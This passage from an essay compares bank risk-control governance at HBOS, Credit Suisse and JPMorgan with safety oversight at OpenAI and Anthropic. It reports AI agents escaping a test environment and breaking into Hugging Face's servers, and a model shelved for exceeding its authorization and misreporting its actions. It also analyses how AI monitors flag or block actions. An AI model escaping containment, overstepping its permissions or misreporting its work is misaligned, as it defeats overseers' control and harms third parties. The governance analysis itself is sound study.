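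Moore told the FSA that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and raising concerns. He described the retail bank as culturally averse to challenge. In a statement reproduced by Kamakura, a risk-management company, he says he warned the board that the sales culture was out of balance with the bank's controls, and that the finance chief stopped the minutes from recording his warning properly. He also says Crosby wrote that the dismissal was "his decision and his alone". HBOS whistleblowers were supposed to report to Moore, so he could not realistically use that channel himself. He sued and settled out of court, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*.

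In that article, Crosby says that the risk function came to report directly to him and that he then asked Moore to leave. The Herald quotes his later denial that the bank had removed Moore "because he was a source of challenge".

HBOS asked KPMG to investigate, with the FSA's agreement. KPMG interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours and reported in April 2005. It found that Moore's poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor in his removal, and it saw no evidence that he had been dismissed for doing his job too well. It also found that HBOS had no defined process for making someone of his rank redundant.

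KPMG was a poor choice of investigator. It audited HBOS, Moore was a former KPMG partner, and one of the two partners on the inquiry had worked in the same team as him. The FSA wanted HBOS to get Moore's formal consent but did not insist. The FCA and PRA called the choice inappropriate even by the standards of the time, but they thought the work looked comprehensive, and Moore told them he had not objected at the outset. Crosby complained to KPMG that it had interviewed far too many people and been needlessly hostile, so the investigators were probably not just doing what he wanted.

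KPMG's finding about relationships doesn't settle the dispute, because a compliance chief can fall out with colleagues by being tactless, by finding problems they would like to ignore, or both. One of Moore's most difficult relationships was with Dawson, a business manager whom HBOS then chose as his boss. Whatever the cause, HBOS was able to remove Moore within weeks of planning to keep him, and the outside investigation began only afterwards.

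Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS. His allegations to the FSA in 2004 were mainly about the retail bank, and he said then that he had good relations with the other divisions. The corporate loans and unstable funding that did so much damage were mostly other people's responsibility.

### Reporting to the business, the chief executive or the board

Wells Fargo's branch business, the Community Bank, had its own risk officer, much as HBOS's divisions had their own risk staff. The officer reported to the head of the Community Bank and had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief risk officer. In April 2017, Wells Fargo's independent directors published their investigation of accounts opened without customers' request. They found that this decentralised structure, along with a habit of deferring to the business units, had hampered the central control departments.

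Wells Fargo scored high in Ellul and Yerramilli's study partly because their index covered the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee, but not whether the risk officer closest to the branches worked for the person who set the branches' sales goals.

Wells Fargo responded by moving the business units' risk staff into a central department under the CRO, so the head of the branches no longer controlled the career of the officer checking them. The bank probably lost some of the early warning that embedded checkers provide, and the change was far from enough to repair its controls. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until June 2025, but the bank had many other problems to fix during those years, so the delay is weak evidence about the effect of the reporting line.

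Centralising the risk function still leaves the CRO dependent on the chief executive, unless the CRO answers to the board. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive or another part of the company. More familiar signs of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no significant link with performance or a negative one.

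That result fits what happened at HBOS, but a cautious board could explain both the reporting line and the better returns. Ellul and Yerramilli faced the same difficulty. Share returns are also an indirect measure of whether a CRO changed any decisions. The study is a reason to prefer a direct line to the board, but it gives little idea of how much difference one would make.

A reporting line also does not determine who can dismiss the CRO. A CRO might report to the directors every quarter even though the chief executive can dismiss her.

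### Requiring the directors to agree

*Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, proposed that a bank's chief executive should not be able to dismiss the chief risk officer (CRO), the head of compliance or the head of internal audit alone. The bank would need the agreement of its non-executive directors to dismiss or sanction any of them. A named non-executive would be personally responsible for protecting each officer's independence. For the CRO, this would be the chair of the board's risk committee, who should also know the banking industry and be strong enough to challenge the executives.

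Suppose a chief executive wants to dismiss a CRO who has opposed the growth of property lending. Under the Commission's rule, he has to explain his reasons to people who don't work for him, and they can ask the CRO for her side before she leaves. The rule may have most of its effect before anyone is dismissed, since a CRO who knows she would get that hearing can press an objection further, and a chief executive who expects to lose may never try to dismiss her.

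The rule would probably not have saved Moore's job. KPMG told the FSA that HBOS's non-executives had criticised him so strongly that the case against him was largely "incontestable", so they would very likely have agreed to his dismissal if the bank had needed their agreement. They may have been right about him, but an executive's complaint about a difficult compliance chief may reach the non-executives long before the compliance chief's own account does.

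Moore told the Commission that risk and compliance officers should report to non-executives, but he had found the non-executives on risk committees "generally inadequate", according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. The HBOS audit committee was similarly weak, as only one of its six members had ever helped run a bank, and he joined in 2007. The Commission's demand for a knowledgeable committee chair is therefore at least as important as the vote on dismissal.

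A chief executive can also replace the head of control without dismissing anyone. HBOS promoted its first group risk director after a year, and a veto on dismissals would not have prevented that. Moore was made redundant during a reorganisation, which a bank might present as a change of structure rather than a judgement on the person. Directors who can block a dismissal but have no say in the appointment may end up protecting someone the chief executive picked for being agreeable.

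Under the Basel Committee's 2015 corporate governance principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO) and other changes to the position. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Disclosure is useful because it gives outsiders a reason to ask questions when the bank would like to avoid them.

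The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought that "mere organisational change", such as new reporting lines, was very unlikely to succeed by itself. In its view, the three lines of defence had failed partly because banks blurred them and partly because the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them. It wanted regulators to examine each bank's controls rigorously.

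Parliament enacted the Commission's central proposal, a regime of personal responsibility for senior managers, in the Banking Reform Act of 2013. When the regime took effect in March 2016, banks had to make named individuals responsible for safeguarding the independence of risk, compliance and internal audit. Separately, the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The Commission's proposal on dismissal also covered the heads of compliance and internal audit. In the United States, a Federal Reserve rule of 2014 required the chief risk officers of the largest bank holding companies to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

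These rules specify who must agree to a dismissal, but they don't define a good reason for one. Such a definition would be hard to write because a bank has to be able to replace a CRO who is simply bad at the job.

### Who chooses the checkers at AI companies

Banking law does not cover AI developers. The EU's Code of Practice does not protect the executive who monitors risk from dismissal, and it has no equivalent of the FSA's power to delay Dawson's appointment. AI companies have mostly set their own rules on appointment and dismissal, and these rules vary considerably.

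The Safety and Security Committee is the OpenAI body most independent of the chief executive. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the October 2025 restructuring, it became a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Its members therefore have more protection from the chief executive than the risk director at HBOS had.

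The committee's members are not full-time staff and depend on employees for most of what they know about a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, does much of the internal review. It weighs the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Because the terms are so short, an executive who finds a member troublesome can wait a few months and appoint someone else instead of dismissing them.

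The leadership of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk has also changed often. The company reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who led its preparedness team, to other research in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over the preparedness work, had stepped down by April 2025. Both were technical experts, unlike the risk directors at HBOS. People in a young industry often change jobs for ordinary reasons, but frequent turnover has some of the same effects whatever its cause. A new head needs time to learn where the problems are and to gain enough standing to win an argument with the head of research.

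Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has the job of making sure that the company designs and carries out its safety framework properly. Under the October 2024 version of the framework, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models and telling the board about serious breaches, but the company did not need the board's agreement to replace the officer. The board has an unusual source of independence, since a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the directors. That independence would help the officer more if the directors had to approve the officer's removal.

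In the same month, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer. A founder has more standing than a hired risk manager and is harder to remove. But a chief science officer also helps to build the models, which puts him in the first line and makes him less separate from the work he checks. A bank would probably not let its head of lending serve as CRO, however well respected. A developer with a scientist in the post can comply with the EU Code's separation requirement by giving the monitoring role to someone else.

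### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident that July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a programme manager.

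OpenAI said it dismissed the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It said its own investigation had confirmed this and found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what each person had done.

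Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about new models being harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own work. They do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that Korbak tried to follow the rules on sharing information with METR while the company was still developing them. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and they say he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

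Wang's case is different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them more specific reasons in private than it gave publicly. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three authors who support AI whistleblowers and criticise OpenAI. OpenAI told Forlini that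 all three researchers had clearly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can share more than the rules allow while sincerely trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI also has secrets it must protect, including some that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and an employer may have legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. The public evidence shows that the three and the company disagree about where the limits were, but not whether the three broke a clear rule. That disagreement is itself a problem for staff whose job includes talking to outside evaluators.

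Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a measure of how OpenAI's staff reacted. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them.

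Unlike Moore, none of these three was the head of a control function, and it was OpenAI's own head of safety who told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him. The Commission's rule would not have applied. It protects the heads of control on the assumption that they will then protect their staff, and it leaves them free to dismiss staff themselves. A head of risk needs that freedom, because otherwise a careless or indiscreet officer could stay in the department indefinitely. But if the head's own position depends on the chief executive, the staff have no more protection than the head does.

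The three had lost their jobs by the time they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, asking to give their side directly. OpenAI could let its committee hear such cases before a dismissal, at least when the employee's work involves checking the company or dealing with its outside evaluators. It could suspend the person's access to secrets during the hearing, so that a short delay would carry little security risk. The committee would still need an investigator who did not answer to the executives involved. The firm that investigated Moore's case had a conflict of interest and began after the decision, but it at least interviewed 28 people and gave the regulator a report that others could later criticise.

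## Power to stop: limits, exceptions and escalation

A head of control who is hard to fire may still lack the power to stop anything. Banks try to give their control staff this power by setting limits, which should force a decision when a risk grows too large. In 2020 and 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse had limits on its dealings with a client, Archegos Capital Management. The bank's staff measured the risk every week and repeatedly saw it exceed the limits, but the bank still lost about $5.5 billion.

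The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of four of the bank's directors. Their law firm conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents. Directors have some interest in blaming the staff below them, but the report quotes emails and minutes at length and strongly criticizes both the business and those responsible for checking it.

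### The client and its swaps

Archegos managed the private fortune of Bill Hwang, whose earlier fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Archegos bet on shares through swaps in which the bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to cover what it might owe. If the price drops and the client can't pay, the bank is left with shares that have lost value, and its main protection is the margin, the money the client deposited at the start.

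Until 2019 Archegos deposited about 20% of the value of its swaps with Credit Suisse. It then asked for better terms, saying that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if the shares behind a $100 million swap doubled in price, the $7.5 million deposit would be less than 4% of the $200 million position. Credit Suisse could demand more margin on three days' notice or end the swaps on any day. It took comfort from these rights, but the investigators concluded that the business never meant to use them, for fear of upsetting the client.

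Two teams watched the account. A first-line risk team inside the business dealt with Archegos directly, and the second-line credit risk team set the limits. The head of the first-line team died in February 2020, and his replacement had spent several years in sales and marketing with Archegos as a client.

### A year above the limits

The credit risk team set limits on two measures. Potential exposure was an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. Scenario exposure was the bank's loss beyond the margin if markets fell by a specified amount.

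| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit | Exposure as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million | 10 |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario exposure, severe crash | $828 million | $250 million | 3.3 |
| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million | 26 |
| 29 September 2020 | Scenario exposure, milder "Bad Week" | $395 million | $250 million | 1.6 |

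In April, the credit risk team responded to a tenfold breach by asking the first-line risk team whether it was comfortable with the margin. Archegos had by then lost so much of its value that the bank had gained an extra right to terminate the swaps. The first-line team, which would have had to ask Archegos for more money, replied that it was comfortable.

In July the first-line team suggested charging more margin when Archegos's portfolio leaned too far in one direction. The credit risk team called this sensible on 10 August, but nobody put it into effect. On 25 August the credit risk team insisted that Archegos could not add to its bets on rising shares at the existing margin. Two weeks later the trading desk renewed six swaps that bet on rising shares, worth $78 million, for two years at a margin of 7.5%.

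Credit Suisse's policy did give the second line a veto, since any trade that took Archegos over its potential exposure limit needed the credit risk team's approval. But the traders did not check that limit before trading and relied on the first-line risk team to manage it. The veto therefore depended on somebody remembering to ask for approval, whereas software at the mortgage bank Berg studied sent each risky application to a risk manager.

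### Exceptions under other names

At the end of August the head of the first-line risk team proposed judging Archegos by a milder scenario, called "Bad Week". It assumed that shares fell by 20% in developed markets and 30% in emerging ones, instead of the usual 30% and 45%. He argued that Archegos held shares in large companies that the bank could sell quickly, so the bank would be exposed for a shorter time. The credit risk team agreed.

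Suppose a client has swaps on $3 billion of developed-market shares and has deposited $200 million in margin. It would lose $900 million in the severe crash scenario, or $700 million after the margin, and $600 million in the Bad Week scenario, or $400 million after the margin. Switching from the first scenario to the second cuts the reported exposure by 43%, even though the client hasn't reduced its position. Archegos was still over its limit after the switch, but changing the scenario had much the same effect as granting an exception, without anyone having to call it one.

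The second line itself made the next exception. The swaps belonged to a British subsidiary, which had its own ceiling of $400 million for clients with Archegos's credit rating, measured under yet another stress scenario. On 25 September the exposure was $799 million. If it stayed above the ceiling until 6 October, the breach would go to the subsidiary's risk committee. On 2 October the credit risk team asked for a temporary ceiling of $900 million until 11 November. It argued that Archegos always met its margin calls and had been willing to reduce its exposure, and warned that suddenly raising margin could irreversibly damage the relationship. A senior risk officer in Britain approved the increase without comment.

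The staff met this deadline, one of the few in the whole affair, by changing which ceiling applied. In December, as part of a wider reorganisation, the bank transferred the swaps to another subsidiary with a ceiling of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded.

In January 2021 the credit risk team downgraded Archegos from BB- to B+, which put it in the bottom third of the bank's hedge fund clients. The bank's guidance allowed a B+ fund at most $10 million of potential exposure. In the same review the team recommended raising Archegos's limit from $20 million to $50 million, and the chief risk officer of the investment bank signed the exception in February. The team also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million. Archegos's own wealth had grown to $9.8 billion by mid-December, which was an argument for larger limits, but that wealth depended on a few shares. Its five largest bets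 on rising prices came to 175% of everything it owned.

### A committee that set no date

Credit Suisse had lost $214 million in March 2020 when another fund, Malachite, defaulted after breaching its limits. The bank responded by creating a Counterparty Oversight Committee to review risky clients, led jointly by the investment bank's CRO and its chief operating officer. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on 29 September 2020, and decided to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting". It set no date for returning to Archegos and no deadline for ending the fund's breaches, and did not discuss it again for more than five months. One member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth", and PwC had used the same word about risk control at HBOS.

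On 29 October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors, the third line, reported that the credit risk team had 180 open breaches caused by new trading or collateral movements and 824 caused by market movements. The first group had been open for an average of 47 days and the second for an average of 100. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of any timetable for ending a breach. The bank had not finished fixing this when Archegos defaulted five months later.

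By February 2021 the credit risk team wanted $1 billion more in margin from Archegos and a return to the severe scenario. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked for $750 million instead, and Archegos agreed to $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money it already kept at the bank.

The bank's engineers calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share holdings to its swaps would have required $3 billion more in margin. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the first-line risk team passed this figure to the credit risk team. He ordered a more lenient set of rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and sent that proposal to Archegos, but Archegos ignored it.

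The Counterparty Oversight Committee met again on 8 March. This time it wanted to move Archegos to the new margin rules within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by mid-March, the bank would ask Archegos for $250 million, less than a fifth of what it had proposed two weeks before.

Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion that the client held at the bank above its required margin. Both risk teams had to approve such payments by then, so the second line could have blocked them, but it approved every one. The bank probably had no right to keep the excess, but it could have raised the required margin on three days' notice, which would have left less excess to pay out.

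The following week, Archegos's main shareholdings fell sharply in value and it could not meet its margin calls. Credit Suisse declared it in default on 26 March. In trying to keep Archegos as a client, the bank lost more than 160 times the roughly $34 million it had earned from it between the start of 2018 and September 2020.

### Where the warnings stopped

Better measurement would not have made much difference at Credit Suisse, because the figures it had, though flawed, were alarming enough. The standard scenarios assumed that the whole market moved together, so Archegos could lower its measured exposure by betting against a share index, even though this gave little protection if shares in its few favourite companies fell. Staff also had reason to distrust potential exposure, since the bank had changed how it calculated the figure in January 2020 and some of the high readings had turned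 out to be errors, but scenario exposure also indicated high risk.

Junior staff also spoke up. On 3 September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that everyone in the first-line risk team he would trust to "have a backbone and push back" had left. His supervisor agreed that the team was doing too little. When they pressed the team again, it said it was making progress.

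The warnings had little effect because senior risk staff accepted the business's reasons for patience. According to Credit Suisse's report, the risk function "adopted the business's justifications" for the breaches. This fits the definition of capture used for the hotel loan, which does not require bad faith. The investigators found no fraud or ill intent. But a credit risk team that asks for a higher ceiling partly because the client is valuable is making the lender's argument. Lack of skill probably contributed too, and the investigators questioned the competence of both sides.

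Nobody told the executives above both sides about the dispute, so they could not settle it. The chief executive of the investment bank and the CRO of the whole group could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March 2021, two days before the default. The sign-off rules partly explain why. A scenario breach above $125 million went to the investment bank's CRO, and only one above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. The breaches of summer 2020 fell between those figures. If the rules had also taken into account how long a breach had lasted, Archegos would have been referred higher up.

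The bank never decided that the risk was worth taking, because nobody with the authority to decide was required to. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and a client that breaches its limits for a year will often recover, but that doesn't excuse much here.

### Deadlines and limits that bind

After the default, Credit Suisse imposed strict deadlines for ending breaches, capped its total exposure to each trading client and set minimum margins. It also dismissed staff from both the business and the risk function. The special committee advised the bank to "treat limits as limits". UBS took over Credit Suisse two years later, so there is no long record of how well the new rules worked.

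The Credit Suisse case suggests that rules granting a veto should prevent a transaction from proceeding until the checker consents. If a trade can go through without that consent, the checker is only giving advice, whatever the policy says. Advice can be enough when the person receiving it has no stake in the revenue, but at Credit Suisse it went to the people who feared losing the client.

The rules also have to name who may grant an exception. It should not be the team that asked for it or the team that has already failed to end the breach. The larger or older the breach, the more senior the approver should be. Any change that has the effect of an exception, such as a new limit, a milder scenario or a transfer to a subsidiary with a higher ceiling, should need the same approval. Otherwise staff will tend to use whichever route needs the fewest signatures.

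An expiry date makes somebody look at the exception again, but it does little if renewal is easy. The October increase had an end date, and the teams asked for a temporary increase twice before the transfer made another one unnecessary. A bank could let the same person extend an exception only once. Any further request would go to someone more senior, with the full history of the breach attached.

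The most important choice is what happens when nobody decides. At Credit Suisse the swaps stayed open and the client could add to them, so delay favoured the business. The opposite rule would cut a position automatically when its deadline passed. That is dangerous because most of the breaches the auditors counted came from market movements, and a bank that demanded cash from hundreds of clients during a panic could cause the defaults it feared.

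A workable compromise treats new trades differently from existing exposure. For example, a breach could block new trades the same day, while the business gets ten working days to bring the exposure back under the limit. After that, the bank would demand more margin unless the group CRO refused in writing. The business could still persuade the CRO to make an exception, but it couldn't prevent the margin call by ignoring emails.

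### Who can stop a release

Delay helps an AI company's checkers before a release, because a finished model stays unreleased until somebody acts. During a training run, or once employees or customers are using the model, delay works against them because the risk continues until somebody acts, as it did while Archegos's swaps stayed open. Rules on deadlines and exceptions matter most during training and use.

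OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability that work like limits. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

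The advisory group therefore has no veto of its own, and neither does the executive who monitors risk under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer had more formal power, since the role's duties in 2024 included approving releases, but the scientist appointed to it also helped to build the models.

There is a case for leaving the decision with the leadership. The chief executive has to answer for the result, and if someone else held a veto, research teams might leave that person to worry about the risks, as Pernell and colleagues suspect traders did once banks had hired CROs. OpenAI's arrangement also puts the decision above both the people who build the models and the people who check them, which Credit Suisse failed to do. But the leaders also answer for revenue, so any recommendation they reject should at least reach the board before the release, in time for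 the directors to act.

These decision rights may change. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Companies also do not always decide alone. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

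OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. A limit on development should lead to this kind of pause. But the pause followed a break-in at another company, so it does not show that the threshold alone would have been enough to prompt it.

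### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A month later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could do more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. She said it also fell short in how it told users about its work. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately.

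Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Journal's story. Concerns from staff at that level led to a year of discussion at Credit Suisse. The public evidence suggests that an internal check worked at OpenAI, where the concerns led the company to shelve a launch planned for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, shortly before its annual developer conference.

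Jain explained the decision, but the published accounts do not say who made it, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether any executive argued for release, or whether anyone asked for an exception. A "bar" implies a threshold, but OpenAI did not say what score would have passed or whether it had set that score before seeing the results. Even the outcome was unclear at first. CNA wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay.

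These gaps matter because a check's independence is tested only when somebody powerful wants to go ahead, and OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to wait. Sam Altman had joined a call for slower AI development earlier that month, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so the sales staff may have agreed with the safety staff. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people.

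The decision also covered only release to users. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships. It is unclear from the accounts whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Monitors that flag and monitors that block

Once a model is in use, many decisions to stop it must be made faster than a committee can make them. An automated monitor can block a suspicious action, which works like a veto built into the transaction, or flag it, which sends a report to a person while the action goes ahead. Flagging is a form of escalation, and it works only if somebody reads the report in time and has the authority to act.

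When a monitor blocks actions instead of only flagging them, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly raises the alarm on one harmless action in a thousand. It produces about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are genuine. If the monitor only flags actions, and each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs ten or eleven people checking alarms full-time. If the monitor blocks actions, it prevents nine harmful ones a day and interrupts about a thousand legitimate ones.

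Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Blocking is better than letting the action through when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In this example *p* is 9 in 1,009, so blocking is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 111 times as much harm as a needless interruption. An agent's break-in at another company would easily meet that threshold, but a badly worded email would not. A developer can therefore block some kinds of action and only flag others.

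The calculation leaves out how people react. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one get used to dismissing alarms, much as Credit Suisse's risk staff learned to discount potential exposure. Product teams whose work keeps being stopped will press for a laxer setting. Monitoring also costs money even when there is no alarm. Constantin puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

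Some monitors avoid part of this trade-off by holding an action until a person has reviewed it. They raise the same difficulty as the breaches at Credit Suisse, because the company has to decide what happens if nobody does the review. If the action goes ahead after an hour, a busy night shift could let any action through unreviewed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 reports that the company trains its models without internet access, and that the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). An automatic block makes sense here because a model being trained this way has no legitimate reason to be online, and false alarms should be rare.

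For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but somebody has to give the instruction. Credit Suisse watched Archegos's swaps break its limits for a year and could have ended them on any day, but did not.

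## Who controls the measure of risk

A risk limit restrains traders only if someone else controls how the risk is measured. At Credit Suisse, staff lowered Archegos's reported exposure by switching to a milder stress scenario while the client kept all its positions. JPMorgan Chase had a more expensive version of this problem in 2012. After one of its trading units broke a limit, the bank adopted a new risk model, written by the unit's own analyst, that halved the measured risk. The unit's portfolio tripled between the start of the year and the end of March, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

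### Value-at-risk

The limit applied to value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a fixed period, at a stated level of confidence. To find the one-day VaR at 95% confidence, a bank can take the market movements from the last 100 trading days and calculate what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each day. Suppose the five worst results are losses of £9 million, £7 million, £6 million, £5 million and £4 million. On the other 95 days the portfolio would have lost less than £4 million or made money, so its VaR is £4 million.

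VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days could be. If the largest loss had been £90 million instead of £9 million, the VaR would still be £4 million. VaR also depends on somebody's choices, such as which days to include. A calmer set of 100 days might give a VaR of £2 million for the same holdings. JPMorgan's standard method averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days.

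A bank examiner gave that description to investigators for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), is the fullest public account of the case. The investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents and listened to traders' recorded phone calls. Four important employees in London refused to speak to them, so the report's account of those men's motives is based on their emails, their calls and notes from the bank's own inquiry.

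### A new model during a breach

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as companies become more or less likely to default. The portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Its trades were so large that the press later wrote about a "London Whale".

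In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky holdings. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent the head of the office a plan for a $13 billion reduction. He expected $7 billion to come from changing the risk models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

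A new VaR model was part of this plan. A member of the office's risk staff had designed the old one, but Martin-Artajo assigned the new one to Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model. Hagan told the Senate investigators that he wrote it in two months and felt rushed. The bank said it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's employee to design the unit's risk model, but its policy allowed this.

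On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its $95 million VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The breach lasted four days, and notices went to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive. Escalation therefore worked much better than at Credit Suisse, but nobody cut the portfolio in response. The office's own chief risk officer told his superior that the most important remedy was the new model, which would reduce the office's VaR by 44%. Martin-Artajo forwarded the message to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

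JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit and put the new model into effect from 27 January. It would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months. Its internal investigation later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

The office's measured VaR fell by half, but its limit stayed at $95 million. If a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, the limit must also fall by half, or the traders can double their positions before they reach it. Bruno Iksil, the head trader, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from taking larger positions in January. The limit had restrained trading until the bank changed the model. By the end of March the portfolio had grown to $157 billion, and the office never breached its VaR limit again.

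The bank had a respectable case for replacing the old model, but it should have finished its review before letting the traders use the new one to end a breach. Losses above a 95% VaR should occur on about a dozen days a year, and Hagan pointed out that the bank had not had one in the previous year, which suggests that the old model overstated the risk. He and the bank also said that the new model took account of more kinds of risk. Hagan had expected it to give higher figures, and he never fully understood why it gave lower ones.

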